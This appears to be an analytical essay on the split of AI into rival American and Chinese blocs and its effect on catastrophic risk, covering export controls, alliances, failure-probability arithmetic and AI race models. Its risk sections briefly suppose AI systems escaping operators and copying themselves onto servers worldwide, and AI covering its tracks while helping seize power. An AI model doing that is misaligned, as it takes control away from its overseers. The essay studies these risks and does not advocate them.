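# Does splitting the world's AI into rival blocs raise or lower catastrophic risk?

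## What a split AI ecosystem is, and how far the split has gone

Artificial intelligence (AI) is fragmented when the technology, and the rules and testing bodies around it, are divided into parts that exchange little with one another. The clearest split is between the United States and China. Each government wants chips, data centres and models that would keep working if the other cut off supplies, and each is recruiting other states as customers and partners. Governments mostly discuss the split in terms of trade and national power. It also affects safety, because a few companies in those two countries build the most capable AI systems, and a serious failure at one of them could harm people everywhere. People disagree about whether the split makes such a failure more or less likely.

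### What the words mean

The AI stack is the set of layers a country or company needs to build and run AI: chips, the data centres and cloud services that house them, software, data, models and applications. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Boston Consulting Group, illustrates the layers with a question typed into a chatbot. The application passes the question to a model hosted on a cloud service, which runs on specialised chips. Data laws, export controls and procurement rules apply across all of these layers and limit which ones a buyer can combine.

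A bloc is a group of states that share a stack or depend on the same leading state for it. Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the AI it relies on, either by building its own or by securing access that others cannot cut off.

Much of the argument about "fragmentation" goes wrong because the word covers three different divisions. A split in technology means that one side's chips, software and models do not work with the other's. A split in access means that some people are not allowed to use models or chips that others can. A split in governance means separate rules, testing bodies and diplomatic forums.

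Any of these can happen without the others. If American laboratories trained only on chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, and Chinese laboratories only on chips from Huawei, both could still submit their models to the same test of, say, whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. The brand of chip would not affect the test, because the tester puts questions and tasks to the finished model. Rules based on the amount of computation used in training would also carry over, since an arithmetic operation counts the same on any hardware.

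There are faint signs of something like this. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reprinted from Forbes, points out that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both single out systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations. American, Chinese, European and Emirati documents also increasingly call for tests of dangerous capabilities before release. The essay relies on a report by a group that campaigns for a global compact, and it plays up the similarities. Even where the rules are similar, they remain separate regimes because each country applies its own rules to its own companies.

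### The layers in late 2026

Hardware has split furthest. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it also tries to control the machines and memory used to make them. Washington has lately allowed more high-end chips through, but Lang and colleagues report that China bars major firms, including Nvidia's largest customer in the country, ByteDance, from deploying them. State-funded data centres in China must use domestic chips. Beijing is betting that forcing reliance on Huawei's Ascend chips will speed up chip design and manufacturing at home. Software adds to the split because most commercial AI code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and engineers would have to rewrite it for CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

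Even here the split is incomplete. In April 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V4, a model it had optimised to run on Ascend chips but trained at least partly on Nvidia chips.

Domestic companies have nearly all of the cloud services market on each side. The American side is much bigger. At the end of 2025 the United States had more than 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity, against 31 in China and 12 in the European Union. These figures count every kind of data centre, so they are only a rough guide to computing power for AI.

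The two countries distribute their models differently, and this matters more for safety than the difference in size. The leading American companies keep their frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) on their own servers. Customers use them over the internet, and the company can cut a customer off. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. They trail the American frontier by some months but are cheaper. In May 2026 the strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies bill for use), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $11.25. In late 2025 total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones, but downloads are a poor measure of overall use because nobody can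 download the best American models.

The US government has responded by promoting an American AI stack abroad. The Commerce Department invited companies to form consortiums that would sell packages covering every layer of the stack, and it excluded participants from "countries of concern", Yang reported in the South China Morning Post. China has used openness as its selling point, but it also has security concerns, and in August 2026 it was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Such limits would begin to close off models, the layer that crosses most easily between the blocs, from the Chinese side.

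### Pax Silica

The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of critical minerals, energy, semiconductors and AI infrastructure among partner countries. Seven states signed its founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The European Union joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August, the declaration had 25 signatories and 35 countries had signed a looser companion text, the AI Opportunity Statement, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

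On 15 November 2026 ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats protecting sensitive AI technology as a shared task. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside the United States and the six other founders. The declaration sets up five working groups on subjects from innovation policy to technology security. It creates no treaty duties and bans no trade, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. The State Department announced in March that it planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

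Pax Silica's obligations are loose so far but could become stricter, and states that joined for secure supplies may find that they have also taken a side. Reuters saw a draft letter in which the State Department tells the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement that they cannot also belong to rival initiatives. The obvious target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not tell whether or when officials would send it. A commentary in Caixin Global reports that Singapore did receive such a letter in August, three months after American officials had assured it that joining did not mean choosing between the United States and China.

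### The June 2026 withdrawal

The year's most telling event for AI access happened within the American bloc. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had just released Fable 5, a general-use version of its strongest system, and offered selected organisations Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for all customers, including Americans.

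The government had given no detailed reasons in writing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards against misuse. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. This account comes from an interested party. The administration feared that hostile users could get past the guardrails of a model with unusual hacking ability, which is a serious concern even if this example was weak.

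Officials relented in stages. They first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored both models to their previous users. In return, the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to work with other firms on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Meanwhile, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 models to entities the government had vetted (RANE, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they now needed to check their users' nationality.

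Even an ally that helps test a model can have no say over whether its citizens can use it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but British users still lost access to the model.

### How other states read it

Foreign governments took the directive as a warning about depending on American models. Researchers from Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a workshop on sovereign AI five days later. Their memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, records that reaction abroad focused mainly on an American "kill switch" over models, and much less on the dangerous capabilities behind the order. The European Union advocated digital sovereignty, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported, and then signed the Pax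 Silica declaration on 25 June, less than two weeks after the directive. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners." Within weeks of the directive, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, forecast that much of the world would lean somewhat more towards Chinese open-weight models, though Chinese models had already taken the lead in downloads months earlier.

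The mixture of protest and signature makes sense given what these states want. The Stanford and Carnegie researchers found that few middle powers believe in technological self-sufficiency. These states' goal might be better called "AI agency", the ability to carry out their own choices in a field that two countries dominate. In practice a government seeks firm guarantees of access to foreign models and chips, and builds enough domestic capacity, often by adapting a foreign open-weight model, to get by if the guarantees fail. It also looks for something to bargain with, such as critical minerals, cheap electricity or a large market. The researchers warn that such leverage may work only once, because suppliers will find other sources after the first threat.

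Many national plans also lack funding and expertise. Some people have discussed a "third stack" that middle powers would build from open models and varied hardware. But these countries would have to agree on standards and pool their purchasing, and the United States could undercut the effort by offering individual members better terms. Most countries outside the two leading powers therefore seem likely to remain customers of one or both existing stacks.

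Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, has called the push for digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", but the June directive probably advanced that push more than any European speech did.

### What still crosses the divide

The Caixin Global commentary argues that governments can count chips and stop them at a border, while model capabilities spread through open weights and distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. It predicts a real break in hardware, with models still crossing between the blocs. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits, though quite a lot of hardware crosses too. Some American-designed chips still reach China, and both sides need the advanced lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing circuits on chips.

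Research papers move between the United States and China more freely than anything else. Lang and colleagues found that Chinese institutions now account for about a third of the most-cited tenth of AI publications, more than American institutions. A laboratory in either country that stopped reading the other's work would fall behind. Open-weight models also move freely, and companies outside the two countries can still combine layers of the American and Chinese stacks at a manageable cost, for now. Multinationals operating in China have less choice. Apple uses Alibaba's models for its AI features there and OpenAI's elsewhere.

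People also move between the blocs, though in smaller numbers and under more suspicion. An order that covered Anthropic's foreign employees had an effect only because American laboratories hire people from abroad. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) points to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, some of them in Beijing and Shanghai, where scientists from both countries discuss extreme risks. Official contact is more limited, but in July 2026 all 193 members of the United Nations could attend the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which Brookings discussed alongside that summer's rival summits.

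### Catastrophic risk and its four routes

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or of a lasting loss of human control or political freedom. AI could lead to such outcomes in four ways.

Misuse is the most widely accepted danger. A terrorist group or a hostile government could use a capable model to design a pathogen or disable power and water systems. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends their operators did not intend and that people can no longer stop or correct them. It is the most debated and hardest to define of the dangers the GCSP essay finds in national risk documents.

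War is the third route. States might fight over chips or over a rival's approaching lead, and AI might speed up a crisis that began for other reasons. Chatham House suggests that separate stacks could affect this risk because a state that shares no systems with its enemy has less reason to fear that a cyberattack will spread back to its own systems.

The last route is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to take and keep control of one or more states. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or leak plans. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that one wicked official can do only limited damage, whereas an AI system might eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies, act in unison and cover its tracks. Most official lists of extreme AI risks omit this danger, perhaps because governments write them.

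Concern about catastrophic risk has done little to drive the split, even though the split is changing the conditions for global safety. The Stanford and Carnegie researchers found that debates about sovereign AI rarely focus on shared catastrophic threats, which many governments consider remote compared with their economic worries.

### Split compared with what?

A claim that fragmentation raises or lowers these risks needs a comparison, and writers often leave theirs unstated. Three alternatives come up most.

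One possibility is a single stack under one state's leadership. This is close to the stated American goal, which Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser quoted by Werbach, described as "American models running on American hardware all over the world." The leading state could impose one set of safety rules on everyone. It could also issue a directive like that of 12 June, and other countries would have no alternative stack to use.

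Another is an open market in which firms in many countries buy chips, cloud services and models from one another and no government cuts anyone off. The years before 2022 came closest to this. Firms depend on each other, which gives states some reason for restraint, but competition continues, and no central authority could stop a dangerous release.

The remaining alternative is a joint international project, in which rival states pool computing power and researchers to build the most capable systems under common control. The United States, China and Russia all belong to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, so rivals can share a large scientific project. But fusion has never promised any of them a decisive military advantage. No such project exists for frontier AI, so its supporters are comparing the present split with an institution whose failures nobody has been able to observe.

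## How the risks of several blocs add up

Replacing a single worldwide AI stack with two separate ones would add a second system that could fail badly, but if one failed, the other might still work. Whether the split makes the world safer depends mostly on how far the harm from a failure spreads and how often both stacks would fail for the same reason.

### Weakest-link, best-shot and local risks

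The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the terms "weakest link" and "best shot" in 1983, in work on public goods. A public good, such as a stable climate, is a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who did not pay for it. Economists had usually treated the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer showed that contributions to some public goods combine differently.

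Hirshleifer's best-known case is an island, Anarchia, whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke against the sea. The lowest stretch sets the protection of the whole island, because the water comes in over it however high the others are. Hirshleifer (1985) wrote this in *From weakest-link to best-shot* as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everybody gets. In a best-shot case, X is the largest contribution instead. Varian's example in *System Reliability and Free Riding* is a city with several walls, of which only the highest matters.

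Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, gives examples of both, taken from the economist Scott Barrett. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link task, because one country that lets the disease survive can reinfect the rest, whereas one capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Wulfsohn puts the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI in the same class as the asteroid, because one country's solution could serve all. That seems right for the knowledge but not for its use, since a method for controlling AI gives no protection against a laboratory that does not apply it.

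The terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" can describe failures as well as contributions. In a weakest-link risk, any one bloc's failure harms everyone. A best-shot risk becomes a catastrophe only if every bloc fails, because a bloc that has not failed can protect or restore the others.

An engineered pathogen is a weakest-link risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a pathway in which a malicious user exploits a model's dangerous biological capabilities to make a weapon, and the weapon's release causes mass casualties. If every model in one bloc refuses to help but a single model in the other bloc does not, the attacker will use that model. The disease then crosses borders regardless of which bloc the model came from.

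As an example of a best-shot risk, suppose a flaw in the AI software running one bloc's power grids, hospitals and payment systems shuts them all down. The other bloc runs different software, so its systems keep working and it can send equipment, food and engineers. The damage is lasting and worldwide only if both blocs' systems fail at the same time. This assumes that the surviving bloc is willing to help and that its rival accepts the help.

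Local risks fit neither pattern because the harm stays mostly where the failure occurs. For example, a small group might use AI to take permanent control of one country and never try to expand. Foreigners would be safe, but they might be unable to undo the takeover.

Flooding can be a local risk even on Hirshleifer's island, as Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. An islander who distrusts the neighbours can build another dyke across the middle of the island and stay dry when the neighbours' side floods. On a square island split between two owners, the cautious one has to build three sides of dyke instead of two. Rapid vaccine production and strict quarantine would be a kind of inner dyke against a pathogen, but they would be expensive and far from certain to work.

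A danger's class therefore depends on the defences around it as well as on the danger itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the failure that starts a disaster from its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover, and they want separate evidence for each step. The classes used here depend on spread and recovery. An AI system that escaped its operators and copied itself onto servers worldwide would be a weakest-link failure, but if it were confined to one bloc's data centres, it might be a local one.

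### When blocs fail independently

Suppose there are n blocs, each with the same probability p of a certain kind of failure within some fixed period, say ten years. Suppose also that the blocs fail independently, meaning that a failure in one gives no information about whether another will fail. The probabilities then multiply.

For a weakest-link risk, the world escapes only if all n blocs avoid failure. One bloc avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The risk is whatever remains:

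Weakest-link risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a best-shot risk, all n blocs have to fail:

Best-shot risk = pⁿ

This example uses a round number, p = 5%, which is not an estimate of the real danger. With one stack (n = 1), both formulas give 5%. With two independent stacks, the weakest-link risk nearly doubles to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the best-shot risk falls by 95% to 0.05², or 0.25%.

With local risks, each person is exposed only to the failure of their own bloc, which has probability p however many other blocs there are. Suppose two blocs each contain half of humanity, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing. There is a 9.5% chance that exactly one fails and harms half the world, and a 0.25% chance that both fail and harm everyone. On average 5% of people are harmed, the same as with a single stack, but the harm is much less likely to reach everyone at once. Someone who thinks a worldwide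 disaster is more than twice as bad as one that strikes half the world, perhaps because nobody would be left outside to help rebuild, will count that as a gain from the split.

### Failures with a common cause

The risks from rival blocs are unlikely to be fully independent, because their engineers read the same papers and some of their models learned from the same text or from one another's outputs. Reliability engineers met this problem long ago in plants whose backup pumps and sensors failed together. They call it common-cause failure, which means that several systems fail because they share a flaw or an outside trigger.

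When several components fail from a shared cause, engineers distinguish the root cause, which is why one component failed, from the coupling factor, which is why the others failed with it. Marvin Rausand writes in *Common Cause Failures* that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities, such as the same design, hardware, software, staff, procedures or location. American and Chinese laboratories increasingly differ in hardware and have always differed in location, but their designs are much more similar.

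Failures with a shared cause need not happen at the same moment. In Rausand's example, humid air makes every gas detector in a room more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between one failure and the next. Likewise, a flaw in a training method that both blocs use might show up in one bloc months before the other, which would leave time for a warning.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put a number on this. It splits each component's failure probability into a part from the component's own causes and a part from a cause that strikes every component. The second part's share of the total is called beta, written b here. If one bloc has failed, b is the probability that the cause was shared and the other blocs have failed too. Engineers developed the model mainly for hardware, but *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted it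 to software in digital control systems, which resemble AI more than hardware does.

For n blocs, the common cause occurs with probability bp, and each bloc fails from its own causes with probability (1 − b)p. The world avoids every failure only if the common cause stays away and each bloc also avoids its own causes. That gives

Weakest-link risk = 1 − (1 − bp)(1 − (1 − b)p)ⁿ

All the blocs fail if the common cause strikes or, when it does not, if each happens to fail separately:

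Best-shot risk = bp + (1 − bp)((1 − b)p)ⁿ

Now set p at 5% again and b at 0.5, so that half of each bloc's risk comes from the common cause. The common cause then has a probability of 2.5%, and so do each bloc's own causes. With two blocs the weakest-link risk is 1 − 0.975³, about 7.3%. The best-shot risk is 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.025², about 2.6%. (Both kinds of cause can strike the same bloc, so its total risk is really 4.94%. The difference is too small to matter here.)

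| Stacks, each with a failure probability of about 5% | Weakest-link risk | Best-shot risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two, independent | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two, b = 0.1 | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Two, b = 0.5 | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Five, independent | 22.6% | below 0.0001% |
| Five, b = 0.5 | 14.1% | 2.5% |

Even a small common cause raises the best-shot risk substantially. At b = 0.1, only a tenth of each bloc's failures come from the shared source, yet the chance that both fail is nearly three times what it would be if they were independent, because the other nine-tenths rarely coincide. Adding more blocs barely helps. Going from two blocs to five at b = 0.5 lowers the best-shot risk from 2.6% to 2.5%, and no number of blocs could lower it below the probability of the common cause itself, which is 2.5%. In the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025)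 states the same limit for redundant systems in general and adds that, where common causes are significant, going beyond two or three identical units usually improves reliability little.

It is hard to say what b should be for AI. Jones puts common causes at about a tenth of all failures in engineered systems. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on them. Designers of such equipment deliberately separate the parts. Nobody designed the American and Chinese stacks to back each other up, and information still flows between them, so b could be far higher. The evidence on how similarly models fail comes later, and until then 0.5 is only a convenient middle value.

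### Why diversity can raise the risk

Weakest-link risk rises as the two blocs become less alike, though many people expect differences to make systems safer. In the table, it rises from 5% when the blocs always fail together to 9.75% when their failures are independent.

Two blocs might each fail in 500 of 10,000 possible futures. If they always fail together, 500 futures contain a failure. If they fail independently, both fail in 25 futures and only one fails in 950, so 975 futures contain a failure. Diversity spreads the same 1,000 failures over more futures. This is better for a best-shot risk, where the world survives if only one bloc fails, but worse for a weakest-link risk, where any failure is a catastrophe.

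With two blocs, independence raises the weakest-link risk by exactly as much as it lowers the best-shot risk. The chance that at least one bloc fails plus the chance that both fail always equals 2p, because the sum counts each bloc's failures once. When p is 5%, each risk changes by 4.75 percentage points. So at a fixed p, which effect matters more depends on which kind of danger is more common, which is an empirical question. With more than two blocs, the changes are no longer equal. Five independent blocs add more than 17 points to the weakest-link risk, while the best-shot risk can fall by at most 5 points.

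To match the single stack on weakest-link risk, two independent blocs would each have to be about twice as safe. If each has a 2.5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.975², or 4.94%, just under the single stack's 5%. In general, each of n independent blocs needs a failure probability of roughly p/n, where p is the single stack's. Two blocs with a 2.5% chance of failure each would also have a best-shot risk of only 0.06%, so they would have lower risk than the single stack on both measures. But if the split cuts each bloc off from the other's research, testing and warnings, each would have to become twice as safe without them.

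Much of this depends on holding p fixed, and there is a good objection to that. Rausand notes that because the beta-factor model keeps the total failure rate constant, removing a common cause raises the calculated rate of independent failures, even though the components are no worse. The C-factor model instead expresses common-cause failures as a fraction of the independent ones, so removing a shared cause lowers the total.

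In the two-bloc example, the common cause carries a 2.5% risk and each bloc's own causes carry another 2.5%, which gives a weakest-link risk of 7.3%. Removing the common cause lowers this to 4.9% if nothing replaces it, but raises it to 9.75% if each bloc acquires another 2.5% risk of its own.

Both can happen in AI. When researchers find a flaw in a training method that everyone uses and both blocs fix it, a shared danger disappears and no new one replaces it. When a Chinese laboratory rewrites its Nvidia code for Huawei's software, it leaves behind some old bugs and introduces others, and the newer platform has had fewer users to find them. Building a separate stack mostly replaces old risks with new ones, so the fixed-p assumption is probably closer to the truth for a split between blocs than for safety research in general. If the replacements are worse than the originals, the assumption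 might even understate the risk of a split.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas take p, each bloc's probability of failure, as given, but the split changes p. Rivalry may lead laboratories to skip tests, and a bloc that cannot learn from its rival's accidents may repeat them. But competition may also produce better safety methods. Small changes in p can matter more than the structure. If rivalry raised p from 5% to 7%, the weakest-link risk of two independent blocs would rise from 9.75% to 13.5%. That increase is nearly as large as the one caused by the split, from 5% to 9.75%.

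Incentives to be careful also differ with the kind of risk. Firms and states tend to do too little safety work because they bear the burden themselves while others share the benefits, as *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues. That paper allows that a great power might find safety work worth doing alone, but warns that uncoordinated decisions could still intensify a race. The temptation to free ride, or leave the work to others, should be strongest in best-shot cases, where one success serves everyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports an experiment in which people contributed in turn, and free riding was greatest under best-shot rules and least under weakest-link rules. A bloc that counts on its rival to keep a backup running may neglect its own, and the tiny best-shot figures in the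 table would then be too low.

Under weakest-link rules, the danger is distrust. In a textbook game that Brooks reproduces, two players can each contribute 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. If both do, each gains 1. A player who contributes alone loses 1, and if neither contributes, nobody gains or loses. Each player therefore does best by matching what the other does. Similarly, a government that expects the other bloc to release a dangerous model has less reason to hold its own laboratories back, even though both blocs would prefer that neither release one.

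In Varian's analysis, when the members of a weakest-link system differ, the one for whom effort is least worthwhile sets the level for all. A larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is hardly worthwhile, so reliability falls as members join. If all the members are identical, Varian finds, their number doesn't affect how much effort they make. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ still rises with n among equally careful blocs, because each one adds its own chance of failure.

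The blocs also affect one another. Common-cause failure covers blocs that fail from a shared source, but not cascades, in which one failure causes another. For example, a collapse of computing services in one bloc could cause a financial crisis in the other, or an accident that looked like an attack could start a war. A failure in one bloc could also lower the risk in the other. Rausand mentions machines that shake or heat each other, so that when one stops for repair, the other runs in better conditions. Similarly, a frightening accident in one bloc might make the other more careful.

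Models of this type usually assume that removing some components leaves the failure probabilities of the rest unchanged. That is reasonable for gas detectors but much less so for two superpowers, since an American laboratory without a Chinese competitor would face different deadlines, investors and political arguments in Washington. The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause affects either every bloc or none, which is harmless with two blocs but would misdescribe a world with three. For example, a "third stack" built by middle powers on Chinese open-weight models would share many flaws with China's AI and fewer with America's.

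## Racing between separate AI blocs

The most common argument against a split is that it raises each bloc's own chance of failure, p, because each side skimps on safety, fearing that the other will build the most powerful AI first.

The argument has three premises. First, the advantage of finishing ahead is so large that falling behind looks like a disaster. Second, safety work slows development, so a developer can't be both careful and fast. Third, neither side can see what the other is doing or hold it to a promise, so they can't agree to slow down together. If all three are true, a bloc that tests its models thoroughly loses ground and is still exposed to whatever its less careful rival builds.

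*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety. Officials might even tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The split between blocs matters most for whether rivals can see what each other is doing and hold each other to agreements. Two companies in one country answer to the same courts and regulators, but the US and Chinese governments answer to no common authority.

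### Skill minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument as a simple game in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the losers took.

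A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, determines how much skill affects who wins. When μ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes the winner, but when μ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

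Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n, so the loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that figure is above 1. Two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) with μ = 1 would each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%.

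The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so skill varies over twice as wide a range as safety. The percentages illustrate the game and are not forecasts.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
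| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

The danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If each team knows only its own skill, the winner is likely to have cut corners mainly when all the teams are weak. If everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens much more often. But when enmity is low and μ is small, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

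Here n counts laboratories rather than blocs, since each bloc contains several. Dividing the same five laboratories into two hostile camps leaves n at five and raises enmity, e. In the table, doubling enmity among five teams raises the chance of disaster from 20–45% to 60–67%. In this model, the split raises risk by increasing hostility rather than the number of competitors.

### When the better team can lose

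The highest score always wins in that game, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, m. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52.5% of the time at m = 1 and more than 99% of the time at m = 50.

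The race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a lead matters more and luck matters less, because a small cut in safety then adds more to a state's chance of winning. When luck plays a large part, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy, since a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. In the model's main numerical example, secrecy becomes safer only once decisiveness (m) passes 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

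They find the same forces in history. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and American scientists hid their work. Secrecy did harm in the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

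In one extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the danger because both states test or use the technology. Safety then becomes a public good, and its equilibrium level falls. This extension is closer to a world of two AI blocs than a model in which only the winner's precautions matter, since both blocs already run powerful systems and neither will switch its own off when the other pulls ahead.

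### Races that can stop

In these games, each developer chooses its level of safety only once. In newer models, developers can watch each other and slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop scaling up a technology that might destroy them both. Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 10% and carry a 15% chance of disaster. The firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both eventually stop. If each learns this slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, and it is the only stable outcome if each firm has little trust that the other is rational. Learning faster isn't always better, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

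In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists model firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When risk is low, only racing is stable. When risk is high, only restraint is, and in between either can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal progress for a while and build a lead before its rival responds. The economists wrote about companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

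Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but they studied a different kind of knowledge. A competitor that learns its rival is almost as strong has a reason to hurry, while one that learns its rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too. A published ranking of Chinese and American models shows how close the rivals are but very little about whether either has slowed down.

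*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states. Each either pauses work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or races at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. If they come to see catastrophe as worse, a mutual pause becomes possible if they trust each other, and eventually each prefers to pause whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause looks small at present.

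### How far behind China is

Estimates of how close the race is depend partly on who makes them. The best-documented one comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. V4 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with American models that were only two months old.

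The choice of test explains much of the difference. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on all three mathematics competitions. It was 33 points behind on an abstract reasoning test and 34 behind on a programming test, both of which use tasks that are not public. Public questions may have appeared in a model's training data, and a developer can choose which scores to report. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It works for a government with a stake in the answer, but it published its scores and method. The eight-month figure is the better supported of the two.

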